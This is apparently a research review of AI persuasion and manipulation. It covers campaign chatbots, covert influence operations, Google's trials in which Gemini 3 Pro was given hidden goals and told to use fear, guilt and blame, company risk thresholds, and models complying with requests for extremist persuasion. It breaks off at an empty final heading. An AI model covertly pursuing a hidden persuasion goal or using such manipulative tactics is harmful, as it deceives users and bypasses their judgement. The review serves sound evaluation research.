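Outside the laboratory, most people never start a conversation with a campaign's AI. In March 2024, the company Civox made calls for the candidate Matt Diemer using an artificial voice that introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer". The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that most people hung up within seconds. Civox said that fewer than 10% of people pick up automated calls, whether the voice is human or artificial.

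Campaigns used more capable text chatbots in 2026. The group Defend Our Courts used one to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or roughly 0.9%, replied.

Figures for the midterm elections in November are similarly low. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

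Companies that sell the service give higher numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. The company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts, or if the company does not count a single reply as a conversation.

The effect on everyone a campaign contacts is

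average effect = share who listen × effect on those who listen

If the Wisconsin chatbot had moved everyone who replied by ten points, the average across everyone it texted would have been only 0.09 points. Doubling either its persuasiveness or the number of replies would have raised this to 0.18. Reaching people is also expensive, which limits the savings from AI even though it makes conversation itself almost free. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with a fixed budget could therefore persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many voters with AI, which is a useful but modest advantage.

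Text messages may also be a poor way to reach people, because campaigns had already overused them before AI arrived. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports a small effect for political texts in general. One Ohio voter told NPR that the messages, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed".

### Covert influence operations

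Secret campaigns run from Russia, China and Iran have been no more successful at attracting an audience, at least those that OpenAI has caught using its models. Tadepalli cites the company's first report on them, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which rated five operations on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it, and none of the five scored above 2. Tadepalli adds that because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations had ChatGPT write the replies.

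OpenAI could report only the operations it found, and a more careful operation might attract real readers without being noticed. The five operations also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But their main problem was that they lacked an audience, which better arguments would do little to fix.

### What the missing effects mean

Tadepalli argues, partly from the midterm results, that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. By Tadepalli's account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it. If the adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

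This is evidence against a huge Republican gain from AI adverts, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong by several points, and Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. An advert also can't reply to a voter, so its failure is weak evidence about whether AI can persuade people in conversation. Spending on AI-generated adverts also leaves out other ways campaigns use AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were using a company called Aaru to simulate groups of voters and predict their reactions to adverts.

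In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives a best guess that current AI's skill at persuasion is between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world.

Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Linch counts attracting attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies, whereas the experiments measure what happens once somebody is listening. An AI could be better than any debater in conversation and still be less persuasive than professionals by Linch's broader definition.

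It also matters why people don't listen. If human campaigners get many more replies through the same channel, AI lacks a skill that better models might learn. If people ignore humans and AI alike, the limit lies with the listeners or the channel. Civox says people rarely answer automated calls with either kind of voice, which points to the second explanation. But Civox sells these calls, and its statement compares voices rather than human and AI persuaders.

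Linch also discusses evidence that experiments understate AI's ability, including the covert trial on ChangeMyView. Nobody paid the forum's users to listen, but they had asked for opposing arguments. The AI's success there suggests that it can persuade people outside the laboratory when they want to hear the other side. This is consistent with Tadepalli's view that attention is the main obstacle.

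AI might also have had little visible effect because few campaigns used it for conversation. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, told NPR that it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and reached about half of its target of 100 for 2026. Some of the chatbots were also used for purposes other than persuasion. CBS News describes them recording what voters care about and, "in some cases", trying to change their minds.

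The campaigns may also have used AI badly. Convos tells its chatbots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. This might attract more replies than a long message, but it gives up the long, factual messages that seem to have given AI much of its advantage over human experts. A chatbot could open with one sentence and give more detail to people who ask, but no published trial has shown how well that works with voters.

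Even a real effect would be hard to see in election results. If 1% of people reply to a campaign's text, and a tenth of those who reply switch to its candidate, the candidate's share of the vote among everyone texted rises by 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need to know how almost 4 million people who were texted voted, and how almost 4 million who weren't texted voted.

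A much smaller trial would be enough if researchers randomly assigned only the people who replied. Half could talk to a chatbot that argues for a candidate, and half to one that only explains how to vote. With 5,000 people in each half, about as many as replied in Wisconsin, researchers could reliably detect a change of three percentage points. This trial would separate the chatbot's persuasive skill from the difficulty of getting people to reply, which election results can't do.

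### Assistants that people already consult

A persuader already has the attention of someone who comes to it with a question. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the midterms may have been the first US elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. It describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman.

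This removes the largest obstacle that campaign texts face. If one voter in ten asked an assistant about a race, and its answers moved those voters by three points, the average effect across all voters would be 0.3 points. That would be more than three times the effect of the Wisconsin texts in the earlier example, even though each listener would move less than a third as far.

But an assistant's answer does not necessarily serve a campaign. The voter in Los Angeles had already decided what she wanted, and Claude suggested how to achieve it. Campaigns also don't control the assistants, though they may be able to influence them indirectly. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots explained the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study concluded that models are more likely to present a party's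 case coherently when its campaign material, official records and media coverage all frame an issue the same way.

The company that runs an assistant has more direct control, but people who use the assistant don't always attend to the subject the company cares about. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, people used the chatbot regularly, but their conversations rarely gave it a chance to mention basic income. Voters who ask whom to vote for have raised the subject themselves, so their case is closer to that trial's single open conversation, which had a much larger effect.

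Prior beliefs still matter when people ask for advice, and an obvious bias would probably make many of them distrust the answer. An assistant could bias its answer less obviously by choosing which true facts to mention. A user who thinks the facts were chosen fairly would give them too much weight, like the judge who doesn't know that the prosecutor has repeated the test. The 60% limit would then no longer apply, but the user could still discover the bias by asking a second assistant or reading a voter guide.

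## Manipulation trials and company risk thresholds

An assistant that secretly favours one side can also play on a user's fear, guilt or distrust of other people. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether telling Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use such tactics made it more effective. Their nine experiments, published in March 2026, involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Google uses trials like these to judge whether a new model is dangerously manipulative.

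### Two sets of instructions

Each experiment divided people into three groups of roughly equal size. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second group talked to the same model, also with a hidden goal, but it had no instructions to manipulate and was told not to invent information or deceive. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The third group turned over six cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

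In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other with fewer risks.

Most of the experiments in earlier sections compared AI with a control group that received no persuasion. Here the control group's cards were persuasive too, so an AI that did as well as the cards would appear to have no effect, even if both had changed people's minds considerably. The results show how much more persuasive a conversation with AI is than a short, biased leaflet, so they are not comparable with the effects in those other experiments.

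### Four yes-or-no measures

The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. People who began on the persuader's side, or at exactly 50, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. People who began on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint.

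The other two measures were actions. People could agree to sign a petition in the policy experiments, or to consult an adviser in the investment and supplement experiments. They could also commit part of a bonus by donating it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment strategy or giving it up for a trial of the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues report each result as an odds ratio against the cards. This table converts their counts into percentages, which are easier to compare. The last column shows whether the two versions of the model differed significantly.

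| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI with goal only | AI told to manipulate | Significant difference between AI versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
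| Finance | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In policy and finance, the AI kept most of its advantage over the cards even when it was not told to manipulate. Among people who opposed a policy, the version told to manipulate flipped about 18 percentage points more than the cards did, and the version given only a goal flipped 14 points more.

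### More manipulation, little more effect

The researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, blaming an outside group, and making people doubt their own perception. Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change any of the four policy outcomes.

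The instruction may still have had some effect. The gap in flipped beliefs was between three and four points, with a margin of error of about six. The instruction could therefore have raised the share of people who changed sides by almost ten points, or slightly reduced it.

Before rounding, the manipulative version did better on all 12 outcomes in the table. The six belief results come from separate groups of people, so if the instruction made no difference, the chance of all six favouring the manipulative version would be one in 64. The action results add less evidence because they come from the same people. Together, these results suggest that telling the model to manipulate made it slightly more effective overall, although the policy experiments were too small to show this by themselves.

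The difference between the groups also understates any effect of manipulative cues, because the model given only a goal sometimes used them too. If each conversation had five replies, and each reply independently had the measured chance of containing a cue, about 84% of people in the manipulative group would see at least one, compared with 37% in the goal-only group. If seeing a cue made someone eight percentage points more likely to change sides, the groups would differ by less than four points. In practice, cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages.

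### Why extra cues might not help

One possible explanation is a listener limit, meaning that the arguments alone persuaded everyone who was open to changing their mind about a policy, so adding appeals to fear or guilt persuaded nobody else. In the contest between AI and human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the persuader's position supported it after talking to AI, which is close to the 46% and 49% here. But the two studies used different issues and countries, so the match may be a coincidence. In the finance experiments, 65% of opponents switched sides on the same kind of measure, so any such limit would apply to these policies, not to beliefs in general.

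There is more direct evidence that some of the tactics don't work. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Fear, blame and guilt were the three most common cues. An instruction that produced more of all three could therefore have helped persuade some people and backfired with others, with little effect on average.

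These correlations do not prove that appeals to guilt put people off, because the model may have resorted to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. Randomly assigning a single tactic to each conversation would show which tactics work.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The language model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on expert-labelled examples, but on a harder set of mostly doubtful cases it agreed with two human judges only 57% of the time. Under the study's definition, a warning that a policy will lead to job losses is a manipulative appeal to fear if it exaggerates the danger, and an ordinary argument if it doesn't. Some of the extra cues counted as manipulation may therefore have been forceful but fair arguments.

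The yes-or-no outcomes also hid some changes in opinion. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as flipped, but someone who moved from 10 to 49 did not. If final opinions follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off, converting them to yes-or-no answers discards about 36% of the information about an average difference, which is equivalent to losing more than a third of the participants. This helps explain the wide margins of error, but it can't fully explain the policy results, because the researchers did find differences in finance and health using equally coarse measures. Since they recorded beliefs from 0 to 100, analysing the original answers would be an easy way to get a more precise estimate.

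### Health, finance and the choice of comparison

In the health experiments, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, the largest gap in the trial. The increase may have had little to do with manipulative cues. The researchers did not count cues in the health or finance conversations because they had checked the accuracy of their counting method only on policy conversations.

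Another explanation, suggested by participants' ratings, is that the instruction to manipulate may have worked partly by making a dull conversation better. In the health experiments, participants rated the version with only a goal 2.78 for knowledge on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. They also found it repetitive and not very helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information it had about the supplements. The manipulative version got 3.32 for knowledge, and participants found it somewhat more helpful and less repetitive.

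The researchers conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. In finance, the AI strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the people who already leaned that way, while the cards did so for only 17%. In health, the AI's share was higher, at 59%, but the cards did almost as well. The health cards were reviews from an invented focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

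The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to take action and commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these figures combine the people who talked to AI with those who saw the cards, they don't show that AI is more persuasive in India. They do suggest that readiness to act in an online study varies between countries.

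### What research ethics rules out

Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to find out whether an AI can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups. They stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look these up, and told them the truth afterwards.

The sums of money were also small. The policy experiments offered British participants a £3 bonus, and they could donate any part of it. In the finance experiments, they could keep an extra £1 or invest it, believing it might double, stay the same or fall by half. If those three results were equally likely, investing would return £1.17 on average, so choosing to invest was reasonable and does not show that anyone was manipulated. The published definition of this measure also does not require people to have followed the model's advice, so someone who ignored the AI and invested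 in their own strategy could apparently count as a success for the AI.

Larger stakes might make people either harder or easier to manipulate. Someone investing their life savings might ask a bank or a relative for advice, which participants in the experiment could not do. People also have no earlier opinion of an invented supplement, so they may be unusually easy to persuade about it. On the other hand, a person who can lose only 50p has little to fear, so the same appeal to fear might have much more effect on a frightened patient or someone in debt.

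King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. King adds that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. Until such tests exist, a low score does not set an upper limit on how much the same model could harm someone's savings or health.

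Ethics also restricted the persuader. The researchers ran additional conversations in which a language model played the participant, partly because the persuader could then behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with people. When the persuader was instructed to manipulate, 64.5% of replies in those conversations contained a cue, about twice the rate with real participants. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently. Still, an ethical trial could not show whether that extra aggression would affect people more.

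### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google added manipulation to its risk thresholds in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). It published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, in April 2026. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

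The expected harm depends on more than a model's persuasiveness:

expected harm = people reached × share who are moved × harm to each person moved

The trials estimate only the second of these quantities, in a setting where the harm to each person is close to zero. Suppose a manipulative model changes the decisions of 3% of the people it talks to, and each of them loses £1,000 on average. The total loss would be £30 million if the model reached a million people and £3 billion if it reached 100 million, but its trial score would be the same in both cases. Google has not published a formula for converting a trial result into expected harm, so this step depends on expert judgement.

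As an early warning, Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to cross before it reaches the risk threshold itself. If a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the risk threshold and plans a response. A model that reaches the risk threshold needs a written argument that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and Google reviews this argument before releasing the model to outside users. It may also consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards.

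Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. This tier applies to biological and other weapons and to models that might undermine human control, but not to manipulation. A model that could defraud many people of small sums might therefore cause real damage without reaching any manipulation threshold in the framework.

### A flat result for Gemini 3 Pro

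Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. In an earlier trial with 610 British participants, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the new model had not come near the alert thresholds and was well short of the risk threshold.

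Google did not count the increase in manipulative cues towards the threshold because it bases its decision mainly on how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, since a clumsy attempt may do little damage. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their judgement. A company that shared this view could set a separate limit on how often a model tries to manipulate people, without waiting for evidence that the attempts succeed.

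The trial was too small to show that the two models were equally effective, and it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. A total of 421 participants talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and had the option of using manipulative tactics. Even if each model had that many participants, a comparison between them would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for an outcome near 50%. For flipped beliefs, which apply to only about half of the participants, the margin would be about ten points.

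A small improvement might not matter if both models were far below the alert threshold. But Google does not give a number for that threshold in its discussion of manipulation, so outsiders can't check how far below it the models were.

The same report shows how a company can use a harder test when a model nearly reaches the top score on an existing one. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older cybersecurity test, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. That result crossed an alert threshold, so Google then gave the model 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, which gave Google a reason to conclude that it was still below the cybersecurity threshold. A harder manipulation test would need participants with more to lose, and research ethics limits how much a company can ask them to risk.

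Google still assesses its models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on manipulation that covers threat models, an assessment against the threshold and testing by outside organisations. The report's evaluation of misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but none on manipulation.

### OpenAI and the European Union

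OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document. It said it would handle the risk through rules about how its models behave and how customers may use them. A model that reached the 95th percentile on OpenAI's old test with Reddit arguments would no longer have triggered safeguards under the framework.

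There is a case for this approach because ratings of short arguments were a poor guide to harm, and a rule against using a model for political campaigning applies however persuasive the model is. But rules about use depend on the company noticing when people break them. With a capability threshold, a company must consider in advance whether its safeguards are strong enough, though the value of doing so depends on how good the test for that capability is.

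According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act bans manipulation through subliminal techniques or the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Researchers cannot directly observe significant harm in a trial designed to avoid it, so regulators would have to infer from small, safe effects whether larger ones were likely, or rely on evidence from people who had already been harmed.

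### Whether a model agrees to help

A model that can manipulate people is less dangerous if it refuses to do so. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, even without tricks to get around its safety training.

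This seems to conflict with Google's report, which describes an outside evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and threats to democracy. The evaluators found few overtly harmful responses. The two tests may have measured different things. A polite, well-written case for an extreme position might not count as overtly harmful, and many of the prompts may not have asked for persuasion.

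Researchers can test refusals without exposing anyone to the model's arguments, so they can use far more dangerous topics than they could in an experiment with human listeners. Refusals affect who can use a model's persuasive ability, but the refusal rate does not measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got around its safeguards. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that Gemini 3 Pro would have given much more help with extremist propaganda than its main competitors, even though Google was the company with a manipulation threshold and had correctly reported that the model was below it.

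## Telling the limits apart and forecasting past a plateau

When two models tie, as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Google's manipulation trial, the tie alone doesn't show what limited their scores. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the test and keep the rest the same.

### Better persuaders and different listeners

If a new persuader scores higher than others with the same kind of listeners and the same questions, neither the listeners nor the answer scale was limiting the lower scores. The newer GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 in this way.

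A tie is harder to interpret because the new persuader may be no better at persuasion, even if it does well at other tasks. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of its persuasive skill, such as a win with other listeners.

Researchers can also keep the same persuader and change the listeners. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants learned about language models by playing the part of a model being trained. They then met persuasive AI agents in three scenarios, including a request for donations and a hotel recommendation. Their odds of giving in were 42% lower than the control group's. For example, if 50% of the control group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would.

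A lower average doesn't explain a plateau, because the training might reduce every model's score equally. The gap between two persuaders is more informative. If they tie with one group but not with another that has the same starting answers, the first group's limits kept a difference in skill from showing. In the debate contest, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 49 overlapping groups of listeners, defined by demographics, politics and psychology. AI had a significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them, so its advantage didn't depend on one unusually open-minded kind of listener.

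### Restricting what the persuader can do

AI lost 4.2 points in that contest when it had to write at the debaters' length and speed. It would have lost none if listeners had already been taking in all they could from 51-word messages.

Coaching slightly eased the same restriction on the human debaters. After coaching, they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, and their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). At the earlier estimate of 2.6 points per doubling of claims, the expected gain was 1.6 points. The result is consistent with both that gain and no gain.

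Two speeds are too few to show where the benefit of extra text ends. A better experiment would limit weak and strong models to 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 words per reply. If both stopped improving at 400 words but improved again when readers had more time, reading time would be the limit.

### Two persuaders and one listener

Two persuaders can also argue opposite sides to the same person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defend opposing statements for three rounds, and a judge picks the winner.

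Having models argue against each other can separate persuaders that tie when they work alone. Suppose model C pushes a listener by 20 points and model D by 40, but the listener never moves more than 10 points from where they started. Each model alone moves the listener by 10. When the two argue opposite sides, the net push is 20 points towards D's side, so the listener moves 10 points that way and D wins.

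If the limit were reading time instead, the models would tie. Suppose the listener can read only enough of each model's text to receive 10 points' worth of argument. The two pushes would then cancel out. A contest can distinguish a limit on how far people will move from a limit on how much they can take in from each persuader. The models need to swap sides in half of the contests, because one side may have the stronger argument.

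Contests can also produce a scale with no upper end. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked 13 students and nine AI systems from 192 debates about British politics. Paid readers compared excerpts from two debates at a time and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers then estimated a strength for each debater with the Bradley–Terry model:

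chance that A beats B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If each new model beats its predecessor 60% of the time, its strength is about 0.4 higher. After ten generations, the newest model would beat the original 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room to improve on that comparison. But it would still beat its immediate predecessor only 60% of the time, so the strength scale could keep rising.

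All nine AI systems ranked above every student when readers judged the debates. The systems did much worse under formal rules of argument, where a debater loses by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing their own, and the students were competitive on that measure. The ranking can therefore depend on how researchers choose the winner, and neither measure shows whether anyone changed their mind.

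### What the tests suggest about each plateau

Nobody has run the full set of tests on any one plateau. The table shows the most useful result so far for each.

| Plateau | Change to the test | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models writing single messages | Conversation instead of a message | GPT-4o gained 2.9 points | The format, probably along with limited model skill |
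| Developers' models in conversation | A better persuader | The newer GPT-4o beat larger models | Differences in post-training |
| Human experts in text chat | AI held to human length and speed | AI only matched the coached debaters | How much a person can write in the time |
| Ratings of AI replies against human ones | Direct comparisons between models | No stable lead for newer models | Little improvement, along with a percentile scale near its limit |
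| Readers spotting AI articles | More experienced readers | They flagged 93% of AI articles, against 57% | The readers' skill |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation | About ten times the effect | Too little exposure to the arguments |
| Instructions to manipulate, on policy | None with enough people | A gap of 3–4 points, with a margin of about 6 | Undecided |

### Simulated listeners

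Tests with people are expensive because people's answers vary so much. If answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models takes about 12,000 people per model, or fewer if researchers adjust for starting answers. Using a language model as the listener is much cheaper because researchers can erase its memory and test every persuader from exactly the same starting point.

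The choice of simulated listener can matter more than the choice of persuader. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, had nine models play people from different backgrounds and measured how much their answers changed after they read an argument. On a scale where 0 means no change, average scores ranged from about 0.04 for the listener model whose answers changed least to 0.25 for the one whose answers changed most. The best persuader scored only about 26% higher than the worst.

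Four of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and had between 1.8 and 14 billion parameters. As a listener, the 7-billion-parameter model moved most, while the 14-billion-parameter model barely moved whichever Qwen model was persuading it. Making the persuader larger had little effect. A test with only the largest Qwen model as the listener would have produced a flat curve because of that listener. Roy's score also counts movement in either direction, so an argument that backfired would look persuasive.

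Longer conversations can reveal differences between models that are hard to see after a single message. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory behind the prosecutor and the judge to build simulations in which a persuader tried to raise a simulated listener's support for a claim, measured from 1 to 7. With one message, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 0.23 points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 0.04. Over three rounds, the gains were 1.27 and 0.42, so the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.85. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained only 0.44 over three rounds, so size alone did not produce DeepSeek-R1's advantage.

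The listener affected this comparison too. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 beat a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by 1.06 points when the listener was Llama-3.1-8B. The lead was 0.47 with a Mistral listener and 0.26 with a Qwen listener.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as persuaders in six-turn debates with simulated listeners. The listeners had detailed personal profiles that the persuaders could not see, and another language model scored the persuasion after each turn. Stronger models kept improving while weaker ones levelled off earlier, and the smaller ones sometimes repeated themselves. Because the same simulated listeners kept responding to the stronger models, the early plateau came from the weaker persuaders.

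### Why simulations may not predict people

A simulated listener doesn't get tired, skim or run out of time, so it can keep responding to extra text after a person would have stopped reading. If persuasion keeps rising as text gets longer in a simulation, that is no evidence that it would keep rising in people.

Models are also poor judges of what changes people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had won a delta for changing someone's view and the other hadn't. The models judged each reply separately while playing the original poster. They were right 54–59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so consistent results from several simulated listeners may reflect a shared mistake. New ideas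 made a reply more persuasive to people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to simulate 391 individual British participants, who read Reddit comments on subjects such as a universal basic income. When the models were given a participant's starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting the final one. Their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated opinions changed more often than the participants' did, but usually by less.

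The simulations failed without the real starting opinions. This is a problem for long conversations, because each round starts from the opinion the simulation produced in the previous round. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk "simulation drift". Longer conversations reveal more differences between models, but errors also accumulate over more rounds.

Han and colleagues checked their simulation against five people in 50 conversations. Persuasion scores from real and simulated listeners correlated at only 0.45. Giving persuaders the listener's full profile raised the simulated score by 18% on average, while in the *Levers* experiments personalisation added just 0.43 points, or about 5% of a typical effect. Differences in the profiles and scores could explain the contrast, but it could also arise because a simulated listener follows its profile more closely than a real person matches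 a short description of themselves.

Simulations are still useful for choosing which models and formats to test on people. Researchers could then check whether simulated and human listeners rank the same models in the same order. In Cheng and You's human check, 45 participants only read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had reacted reasonably, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

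### Forecasting with a slope

The *Levers* experiments found a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a persuasive effect of 10 points to one of 20 would take

(20 − 10) / 1.59 = 6.3

tenfold increases, or about two million times as much compute. A forecaster might reasonably conclude that 20 points is a long way off.

But the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, is worth

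3.5 / 1.59 = 2.2

tenfold increases, or about 160 times the compute. Suppose that compute grows tenfold every two years. Scale alone would take 12.6 years to add 10 points. If developers also found one post-training improvement worth 3.5 points every two years, it would take 3.9 years. Nobody knows how often such improvements will occur, so the forecast depends mostly on a number that the compute curve can't provide.

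The slope is also uncertain, and across its 95% interval the answer ranges from 4.7 to 9.3 tenfold increases. With the much shallower slope for models post-trained by their own developers, the answer would be 31 tenfold increases.

### Straight lines and curves with a ceiling

A good fit to past models doesn't show whether there is a ceiling. The next table compares a straight line with an invented S-shaped curve that cannot exceed 15 points. Both have the same value and slope at today's compute.

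| Compute, compared with today | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| One hundredth | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| The same | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 times | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 times | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| 2 million times | 20.0 | 14.6 |

The two forecasts differ by at most about 0.4 points over the range of past data, which is less than the usual error in one model's score. But one predicts that AI will eventually reach 20 points, and the other predicts that it never will.

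Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line in the *Levers* experiments because a flexible curve was not significantly better at predicting results left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to choose a description of the data, but it does little to rule out a ceiling beyond the range tested.

Even a real ceiling may apply only to the format in which it was measured. For the same model, a conversation was about three points more persuasive than a written message. If conversation adds the same amount for every model, the whole curve moves up without changing shape, but if better models gain more, it also gets steeper. For example, if scores reflect half of a model's skill in messages and three-quarters in conversation, two models that score 4 and 8 with messages would score 6 and 12 in conversation, and the gap between them would grow from 4 to 6.

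The earlier study estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for the persuasive effect of single messages. AI later averaged 13.9 points in live conversation, though on different issues and in a different country. Even if the estimate was correct for single messages, it could have misled a forecaster who applied it to AI persuasion in general.

### Choosing a risk threshold

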